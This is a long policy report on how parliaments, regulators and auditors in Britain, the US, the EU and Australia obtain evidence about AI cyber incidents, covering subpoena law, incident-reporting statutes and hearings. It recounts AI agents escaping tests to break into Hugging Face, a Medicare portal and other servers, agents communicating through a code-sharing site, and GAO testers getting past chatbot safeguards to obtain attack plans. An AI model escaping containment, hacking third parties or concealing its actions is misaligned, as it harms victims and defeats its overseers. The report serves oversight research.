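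Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and an American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The American reasoning is understandable, given the weaknesses Mythos had found in US systems, but the request meant that Britain could lose access to a model even if the developer was willing to share it.

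In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He was confident about access but said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Letters, a hearing and a report

In July, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute. On 7 September its chairman, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that nobody had confirmed the request until that week (Business and Trade Committee (2026)). The summer recess may explain some of the delay, but the institute had taken only a week to make its failed test public.

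On 4 September the chair of the science committee also wrote to Narayan, asking about incident reporting and whether voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan made a written statement on the summer's incidents, including the institute's own. He announced no bill on frontier AI. Because the statement was written, members could not question him immediately, as they can when a minister speaks in the chamber. Later that month the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill.

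Byrne's committee, which had been renamed to match the new department, held an open hearing on 13 October. The programme for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) scheduled three one-hour panels. The first included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were on the second, and de Zoete and two senior civil servants were on the third.

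This was a better arrangement than the US Senate's hearing on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not attend. Members could put the former employees' criticisms to the companies straight away, then ask the government's testers about both. But an hour is short for three or four witnesses, and the questions went well beyond the July test. For instance, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The press had reported the decision two weeks earlier.

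The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The second is the lack of any statutory power to get access to models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and testing or block a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so an answer is due in mid-January 2027.

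On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read out parts of a letter the institute had sent him that weekend, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and said he wanted international agreement that developers should report incidents swiftly. The institute had written to Burnham rather than to Parliament, so MPs heard only the passages he chose to read.

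### Who may see the secret results

Byrne's committee can meet in private, but it has no right to see secret intelligence. The Intelligence and Security Committee does see such material. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so it could ask what the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, learned from the institute's tests. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister must consult the committee but can then keep out of its reports anything that would damage the agencies' work.

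The institute is not an intelligence agency, and the Act lets the Intelligence and Security Committee examine security work elsewhere in government only if a memorandum agreed with the prime minister covers it. The committee can see secrets, but it may therefore have to approach the institute through GCHQ. It may already have asked about the July test in private. The other committee can question de Zoete in public, but without access to his secret results.

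### Agreements or a legal right

Voluntary access has served the institute well when companies were willing. It had Mythos results within days, and it got models with their filters off. The developers also helped it understand what went wrong. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but requiring its engineers to be helpful would be much harder. The institute seems comfortable with this arrangement and writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

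The government has also resisted giving the institute statutory powers. When an MP asked about them in July 2025, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That answer looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when several of the worst incidents involved models that were not yet on sale.

The main argument for a legal right is that a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. A law would help most against a reluctant developer. The European Union already has powers of this kind. A law would help much less if the US government forbade a company to share a model abroad, as it did in June, because British law cannot make the company disobey that order. Britain could refuse to let the company sell an untested model in Britain, but British businesses would then wait longer for a tool that could help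 them find their own security weaknesses.

A legal right would be more useful if it also covered training and internal use, which the institute is not known to have access to under the agreements. The committee's plan for a separate regulator is sensible because the institute could keep working with developers while another body gave the orders. Developers might become more guarded if they expected the institute to pass on everything it learned, so the bill would need to define what the institute must share. The regulator's power to pause high-risk testing should also cover the institute, which left the internet open to its agents in July on its own judgement.

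## What each body can see and what it can compel

Evidence about an AI cyber incident is usually spread across several organisations, and no public body has a right to all of it. The table mainly describes American bodies and adds the European Union's powers where they go further.

| Evidence | Security agencies | Regulators | Legislatures | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Voluntary | Compulsory in the EU, voluntary in the US | Absent, except for versions on sale | Voluntary |
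| Agent logs | Compulsory in a criminal investigation, otherwise voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory by subpoena | Voluntary |
| Internal messages | Compulsory in a criminal investigation, otherwise voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory by subpoena | Voluntary, and rarely offered |
| Incident reports | Voluntary from developers | Compulsory for serious cases in California and the EU | Absent, unless an agency passes them on | Absent until someone publishes them |
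| Victims' records | Compulsory in a criminal investigation, otherwise voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory by subpoena | Voluntary |
| Classified assessments | The agencies write these themselves | Mostly absent | Compulsory for the intelligence committees, mostly absent for others | Absent |

Compulsory powers only let a body start a legal process, which a company may resist for months. The FBI can get an AI agent's logs with a grand jury subpoena or a search warrant, while the NSA and CISA mostly have to ask for them. Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute also need a developer's consent to get access to a model.

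Legal power is a poor guide to who sees the evidence. METR and Redwood Research had no legal powers, yet OpenAI let them read logs from about 1,300 agents. The Senate can compel a company to hand over documents, but nobody has reported that its subcommittee obtained any logs.

### How Congress compels a witness

House and Senate rules let committees issue subpoenas, and each committee decides how much of that power to give its chair. In recent Congresses, the rules of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the parent of Josh Hawley's subcommittee, have let the chair issue a subpoena if the senior member of the other party agrees or doesn't object within 72 hours. If that member objects, the committee has to vote.

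A subpoena also needs a legislative purpose, meaning the information must bear on something Congress could legislate on, fund or oversee, though the inquiry does not have to end in a bill. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's arrest of a banker who had ignored its subpoenas, because his testimony about the Justice Department could help senators decide whether to change the law. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), it overturned a union organiser's contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. The Court added that Congress may not investigate people's affairs just to expose them. But *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) made it very hard to block a subpoena in advance.

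An inquiry into break-ins by AI agents should pass this test easily, because members are already considering laws on audits and liability. The inquiry would be harder to defend if they presented a hearing as a trial of OpenAI, since Congress has no power to prosecute.

A witness can claim a privilege. The Fifth Amendment protects people from compelled self-incrimination, so Sam Altman could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, but it does not protect a company's records. Lawyers disagree more about attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential legal advice. Committees have long treated it as theirs to accept or reject, but the Supreme Court remarked in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep it. After an AI incident, a developer's lawyers may run the internal investigation, and the company can then argue that its most useful account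 of events is privileged legal advice.

Trade secrecy does not excuse a company from complying with a congressional subpoena. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it cut details from the METR and Redwood report, but that alone would be a weak answer to a subpoena. The company could ask the committee to keep the material private, and committees often agree. It would still risk disclosure, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, even if they read a trade secret aloud.

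### When the witness still refuses

If the chair rejects the objections and the witness still won't comply, the committee can vote to recommend contempt to the full House or Senate, which then votes. Todd Garvey of the Congressional Research Service described three ways to proceed from there in *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (2017).

The chamber's simplest option is to refer a contempt case to the Justice Department. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanour punishable by one month to a year in jail. The statute directs the federal prosecutor to bring the case before a grand jury, but administrations of both parties have declined to prosecute their own officials. A conviction also punishes the witness without forcing them to hand over the documents.

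The chamber can instead ask a federal court to order compliance, and a judge can punish anyone who disobeys the order. A statute expressly allows the Senate to do this against private companies and individuals. Each chamber can also arrest a witness itself, as the Senate did with the banker in *McGrain*, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

| Witness | What the committee wanted | Route | Time from subpoena to result |
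|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage, a classified-advertising website | Records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking | Senate lawsuit | About a year, from October 2015, to get most of the documents |
| Eric Holder, attorney general | Records about a failed operation against gun smuggling | House contempt vote and lawsuit | More than seven years, from 2011 to a settlement in 2019 |
| Don McGahn, former White House counsel | Testimony about possible obstruction of justice | House lawsuit | About two years, from 2019 to 2021 |
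| Steve Bannon, former White House adviser | Testimony and records about the attack on the Capitol | Criminal prosecution | Ten months to a conviction in 2022, but no testimony |

Backpage is the closest parallel to an AI developer, because it was a private technology company with no claim to executive privilege. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, a judge ordered the company to comply, and the Supreme Court refused to delay the order. The process still took about a year. By the time a court forced a developer to hand over its records, the developer might have shut down the model involved, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

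House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so a company that received one in the spring of 2027 could hope to delay until it expired in January 2029. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body, so this is less of a problem there.

Most disputes therefore end in negotiation, with committee staff agreeing to a shorter list of documents or reading the most sensitive ones at the office of the company's lawyers. A committee can improve its position by asking the company early, in writing, to preserve its records. The request is not binding, but anyone who then destroys records to obstruct the inquiry may be committing a crime.

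### Executives who live abroad

Congress can subpoena a technology executive in California, but a foreign parliament usually cannot compel that executive to appear unless he or she enters its country. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a House of Commons committee investigating Facebook, which threatened to summon him formally the next time he entered the UK. He did not attend, and members from nine parliaments questioned another Facebook executive instead.

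That November, however, the head of a small American software company came to London on business with internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit in California. The Commons sent an official to his hotel and ordered him to hand them over. He did, although a Californian court had sealed them, and the committee published many of them. The Commons could have done little to enforce the same order while he was in California.

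Australia's Parliament has clearer penalties for contempt. A person can face up to six months in prison or a fine of A$5,000, and a company can be fined A$25,000. Parliament has no practical way to impose these penalties on someone in San Francisco, so Altman could safely decline its invitation, and Jason Kwon came because OpenAI chose to send him. Parliament could summon the company's Australian staff, but they may know little about tests run in the United States. A$25,000 is also a small fine for a company that was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its logs.

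Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency about Claude Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

A legislature in this position does better to give a regulator power over companies that do business in the country, because those companies then have something to lose by refusing.

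### Four reporting laws

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted rules requiring developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The United States also has a general law on cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but companies do not yet have to follow it. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The terms below come from the 2022 act and the rule CISA proposed in 2024, and the final rule may differ.

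| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | CIRCIA, as proposed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The developer | The developer | The victim | The developer |
| Trigger | Injury or death from a loss of control or a stolen model; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Much the same as California | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
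| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | CISA | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
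| Secrecy | Exempt from public records requests, with a yearly anonymised summary | Largely confidential | Exempt from freedom of information requests | Confidential |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No set fine, but CISA can subpoena the information and go to court | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

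California and New York set a high threshold for reporting. If an agent broke into dozens of companies without injuring anyone, its developer might not have to report the incident in either state. The clause on deception might apply if the agent hid what it was doing, but only if its behaviour also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

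CIRCIA has a lower threshold and covers far more organisations. CISA estimated that about 316,000 would have to report (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). An incident counts as substantial if, for example, it seriously affects safety or causes a substantial loss of confidentiality (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). Organisations would also have to keep related records for two years (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026).

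The act is weak on AI incidents because it puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the attack. A large AI developer might have to report a break-in to its own systems, including one by its own agent, but not its agent's break-in to another organisation's systems. The victim has to report that, and may not have noticed it.

CIRCIA does more to keep legislators informed than the state laws do. Once the rule takes effect, CISA must brief congressional leaders and the two homeland security committees every month on the incidents it hears about. California's emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature but does not have to.

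### An agent enters a hospital supplier's server

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian developer is testing an agent when it unexpectedly gets onto the internet and uses a leaked password to enter the server of a company that makes infusion pumps. The company supplies hospitals in New York, California and France. Ten days later the developer finds the break-in in its logs, but the company still hasn't noticed it. If CISA's rule has taken effect as proposed, it would cover makers of this kind of medical device whatever their size.

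| Law | The agent only copies order records | The agent disrupts deliveries and a patient is injured |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no report | The developer tells California by day 25, or within 24 hours if patients are still in immediate danger |
| RAISE Act | Probably no report | The developer tells New York by day 13 |
| CIRCIA | The supplier tells CISA within 72 hours of learning of the break-in, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial | The supplier tells CISA within 72 hours of realising that it has had a substantial incident |
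| EU AI Act | The developer may have to tell the AI Office by day 15, if it signed the code and the break-in counts as a serious breach | The developer tells the AI Office without undue delay, by day 15 or 25 under the code, depending on how it classifies the incident |

None of the four laws expressly requires the developer to tell the supplier. If the agent only copied records, the developer could say nothing and still comply with both state laws. The supplier's 72 hours would not begin, because the supplier would have no reason to believe anything had happened, and the leaked password would still work. This happened with the Medicare portal, where OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about an open vulnerability.

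If a patient is injured, the failed deliveries would probably alert the supplier before the developer looked at its logs. But the supplier would tell CISA about what seemed to be an ordinary intrusion, while the developer would report a loss of control to two states and perhaps the EU, so someone would have to connect the reports. The simplest fix would be a federal requirement that the developer tell both CISA and the victim, with a deadline that starts when the developer has good reason to suspect a break-in.

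*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Business Standard reported that OpenAI has called for national rules that include incident reporting.

### Europe's first requests for information

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers over developers than any American agency. Developers of the most advanced models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to enforce their duties under the AI Act. Until then it could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The duties cover risks such as cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and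 new transparency requirements*.

The office can first demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on what developers tell it. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

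Developers generally have longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). This should matter little for the incidents of 2026, which mostly involved newer models.

The office sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably the better source, because he is a lawyer who represents developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests were the first use of the new powers but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). More than 30 companies received requests, though many of the requests concerned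 copyright.

In October Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the questions about security. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. The office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, about external evaluation, and about how the companies monitor the use of their models. The answers could cover OpenAI's safeguards, which METR and Redwood did not assess.

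It is less clear how binding the requests are. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when the office investigates AI systems rather than the models inside them, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request is itself punishable. If a company refused, the office would probably respond with a formal decision.

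### Whether the EU law covers tests

The larger legal dispute is whether the act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubt that it applies to agents that escape during a test, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official argued that the act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market.

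The Commission's reading makes practical sense, because an escaped agent is no longer confined to the laboratory work that the exemption protects. But the wording still gives developers a serious argument, and a court may eventually have to decide. The argument is stronger for the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, because Arnold and Llerena describe only the research model as unreleased.

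Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack. Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their break-ins before the public heard of them (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). No American agency has said it received such notice of the Hugging Face attack, although both companies are American.

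The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident in which its agents communicated through RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) also noted that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission's reporting form may make companies more willing to report when in doubt, because a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

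The office's powers helped it before it used them. It sought access to Mythos for months, and during that time a Commission spokesman warned that it would get access, if needed, once enforcement began in August. In June, Anthropic agreed to share the model. The company may have had other reasons, but refusing would soon have been much harder.

### The FTC, the accord and the task force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. It investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, so its strongest case would be against a company that promised customers better security than it had. The law applies less clearly when an AI agent breaks into the website of someone who isn't the company's customer. The FTC keeps what it collects confidential,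 so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or settles.

A congressional committee may learn more, because the FTC's governing law does not let the agency withhold confidential material from Congress, though it must tell the company about the request. A committee could therefore ask the FTC for documents that OpenAI has already handed over, without starting its own dispute with the company. The FTC might ask for a delay to protect its investigation, but the delay would probably be shorter than a contempt case.

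The voluntary White House accord of September gives the government no comparable power. Six companies signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. If a company appoints an auditor, a congressional committee can request or subpoena the auditor's report. The FTC might also treat a broken public promise as deception, although the accord's vague wording would make that hard to prove.

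The Super Intelligence Force should make its recommendations by about the start of February 2027. Trump can order federal agencies to share what they know with it. Only Congress can give it a general power to subpoena companies, but Trump could use powers in existing laws. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their largest training runs, and a later president could try to use it to make them report break-ins. The force could also recommend that Congress pass a reporting duty. A law would be harder to undo than an executive order like Biden's, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office.

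### What Congress learned without asking the companies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested four chatbots in the spring of 2026 without telling the companies that make them. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the work. She was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena, but the GAO takes requests from senior members of both parties.

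GAO investigators chose Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok because they were widely used. They randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four refused some requests, but the investigators got past their safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They then checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting sites, and called them "largely viable".

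The GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. It dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. Kevin Walsh of the GAO said the results showed that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

OpenAI and Google objected that the tests were out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson said the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier and that the company had since made considerable improvements, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally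 refused more often and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody independent checked that result.

The objection is partly fair, because the report cannot show how the chatbots behaved in November. But companies replace models so often that they could raise the same objection to almost any government report. These chatbots were on sale to the public in the spring, when a real attacker could have used them. The GAO could largely answer the objection by running its own prompts on the newer models, which would also show whether OpenAI's replay was accurate.

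Anthropic raised a better objection when it asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the study's scope. Without that comparison, the study shows that the safeguards could fail but does not establish that an attacker would gain much as a result. The GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the four chatbots.

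Even so, Congress learned something the companies had not volunteered. The testers needed only ordinary accounts, not a subpoena, and the companies had no chance to prepare. The same method could help assess misuse by showing whether a chatbot on sale will help a user break into a network. It would reveal much less about agent incidents, because customers could not have bought the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

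The tests also showed that outsiders can see little of a company's response. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and two removed parts of the chat histories. The auditors could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee from January and has promised an early hearing on AI risks. She will be able to demand the companies' records, which would show whether anyone had noticed a user planning an attack.

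### Too many logs, too few experts, and secrets

Even if a committee won every legal argument, it would still have to find the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins. OpenAI's review was far larger. Congressional staff could not read that much, and if they used a developer's model to search that developer's logs, they would have the same doubts about the answers as METR and Redwood did.

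A committee would learn more by requesting every log from one test on particular dates, along with the searches the company used to identify suspicious runs, than by asking for everything. It could also have someone independent read a random sample of runs to estimate how many incidents the company's searches had missed.

Oversight bodies would need people who understand agent logs. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical subjects, in 1995. The GAO has since built up a science and technology team, but it serves the whole of Congress. The EU AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The GAO and the AI Office could each hire more specialists, but they would struggle to match the salaries developers pay, and the people they trained might soon leave for the industry.

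Secrecy is harder to solve with money. The executive branch decides what to classify, and a subpoena does not declassify a document. Members who read an assessment of a secret network usually cannot discuss it with outside experts who could judge whether the test was any good. The House and Senate have procedures for publishing classified information against the president's wishes, but members very rarely try to use them. In 2018, the House Intelligence Committee voted to release a memo about FBI surveillance, and Trump, who wanted it published, did not object. A committee could also vote to publish a sentence about how far Mythos got in the NSA's tests. Its members would first have to judge what that sentence might reveal to a foreign intelligence service, and they would have to rely largely on the NSA's advice.

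## What the hearings produced

Six of the seven cases came up at an open hearing, and most of what the witnesses said was already public. But members learned a few useful things and obtained some promises. The table covers the main hearing in each case, and its last column lists only legal changes that the hearing may have influenced.

| Case and hearing | Witnesses | Under oath | Independent evidence beforehand | Main new fact | Commitments, and whether kept | Legal change |
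|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email breach: US House, June 2024 | Microsoft's president | Yes | The review board's report | How much of executives' bonuses depends on security | Act on 16 recommendations; some early progress, but no full outside check | None known |
| Spying with Claude: US House, December 2025 | Anthropic, Google, an encryption company, an investor | Yes | None published | Anthropic took about two weeks to notice | Follow up on which agency it had worked with; no reply in the printed record | None known |
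| Claude Mythos: US Senate, June 2026 | A trade association and three research groups | Unclear | A classified test with no public report | The NSA's director had told a senator about alarming test results | None | None known |
| Hugging Face: US Senate, September 2026 | Five outside experts | Unclear | A report by METR and Redwood researchers, on OpenAI's terms | Sam Altman had declined to attend | None from OpenAI | None known |
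| US government websites | No separate hearing known | – | Traces that Transluce found in public records | – | – | – |
| Medicare portal: Australia, October 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google | Unclear | Little, as the government's review was still under way | The breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email | Notify victims immediately; too early to judge | A reporting duty planned for 2027, mostly for other reasons |
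| British test: House of Commons, October 2026 | Former employees, four developers, government officials | Unclear | The AI Security Institute's report on its own test | None known about the test | None known | The committee proposed a bill; a reply is due in January |

The oath probably made little difference, at least in Washington, where lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without one. An oath also doesn't help when the witness doesn't know the answer. Logan Graham of Anthropic told House members under oath that he was unfamiliar with what CISA could see.

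Independent evidence seems to have mattered more. The Microsoft hearing was the only one where members could question the company about an outside body's findings, and Brad Smith made several specific concessions. In the Claude case the House had no independent findings to put to the company's witness, and in the Hugging Face case the Senate had such findings but no company witness. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and Microsoft may simply have been more willing to apologise than OpenAI would have been.

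Committees also chose their witnesses from a narrow range. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You analysed records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness supply more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. In the American AI cases, no security agency testified at the main hearings. At another House hearing, on 4 June 2026, the chair, Andy Ogles, called CISA's part in the president's new testing order "a central oversight question" (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). No one from CISA testified at that hearing, where the witnesses came from Google, an industry forum, a security start-up and a digital rights group.

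### Waiting for someone to complain

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. Members can inspect samples of an agency's work, like police on patrol, or wait for citizens and interest groups to complain, like firefighters waiting for an alarm. They argued that members sensibly prefer to wait, because patrols take time even when nothing is wrong, while a member who responds to a complaint can take credit with the people who made it. Their argument is theoretical, with examples but no new data.

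Most of the hearings on AI incidents also followed a public disclosure. But oversight that waits for someone to report a problem works only if victims notice the harm. Residents can complain about a polluted river, but Services Australia did not know that an agent had been inside its server. OpenAI, whose own agent had broken in, reported the intrusion, and it had some reason to delay. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruders and announced the attack before OpenAI knew of it.

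Routine inspection is therefore more valuable for AI than one would expect from McCubbins and Schwartz's argument. The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of chatbots were inspections of this kind, as are the British AI Security Institute's evaluations, although the institute needs the developer's consent.

### Five minutes per member

An obvious explanation for the meagre results is that members have too little time and know too little about the technology. At the Claude hearing, for example, Seth Magaziner ran out of time just as he got to regulation, and another member seemed to think the hackers might be hiding inside Anthropic's program.

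Preparation can make up for much of the technical knowledge that members lack. At the Microsoft hearing, members of the same committee got much better answers under the same time limit. They or their staff had read a report that identified weaknesses in Microsoft's account. Clay Higgins needed only a few minutes to ask why a false explanation had stayed on the company's website.

Extra time might also go to speeches. *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Park, 2021) measured grandstanding, defined as using a hearing to send a political message instead of gathering information. Park had people judge a sample of members' statements from the transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016, then trained a program to score the rest. Members with little power over legislation grandstanded more, including minority-party members when the president's party controlled Congress. In a 2023 study,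 she found that members who grandstanded more tended to gain votes at the next election.

House Democrats had little power in December 2025, and two of them used the Claude hearing to attack President Trump's policy on chip sales. One of the two, Magaziner, had also asked the useful question about how long Anthropic took to notice the campaign. A member can do both in five minutes, so grandstanding does not necessarily prevent a good question. Longer turns would therefore be a poor remedy unless members also had better material.

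Committees can hire staff to prepare for hearings. Maggie Hassan, who expects to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has advertised for investigators and an adviser on AI security and safety, according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Even without access to OpenAI's logs, an adviser could tell the committee which ones to request.

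### Getting companies to appear, and to answer

The lack of compulsion clearly mattered in the Hugging Face case. Altman stayed away, and Josh Hawley held his hearing before the deadline for OpenAI's documents. Five days later, on 5 October, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to New York City's council. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, said that all but Meta had agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not come even after the city issued a subpoena.

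The four companies attended, but their replies frustrated Menin, who had asked about liability when a model causes serious financial harm or death. She concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a catastrophe and called their answers "troubling at best". But nobody can calculate that risk reliably, so a precise figure might have been worse than none. The companies would have found it harder to avoid questions about past events.

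California's investigation is better evidence that compulsion works. The state's investigators got OpenAI to say how often it had lost control of its agents, after members of Congress had asked for similar information and got no useful answer. The subpoena may not be the only reason OpenAI answered, since the state had opened its investigation before serving one, but OpenAI knew that the attorney general could go to court.

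However, Smith, Graham and Jason Kwon all testified without a known subpoena. In the Claude case, the House committee did not ask for documents in its letter of invitation, so weak powers can hardly explain why it lacked that evidence.

### Secrecy and the intelligence committees

Secrecy explains the Mythos case well, because only people who know the conditions of the classified test can tell whether Mark Warner described it correctly. It explains the other cases much less well. The missing evidence about Hugging Face and the Medicare portal was mostly in company records, which companies may want to keep confidential but are not state secrets. The traces on government websites were in public archives.

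In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart compared the congressional intelligence committees, which can see secret information, with other committees by how many hearings they held, how long their members served and how many interest groups followed their work. She concluded that intelligence oversight was weak largely because it brings members few rewards from voters or organised groups. Congress had also weakened the committees by limiting how long members could serve on them and leaving most power over the intelligence budget with other committees.

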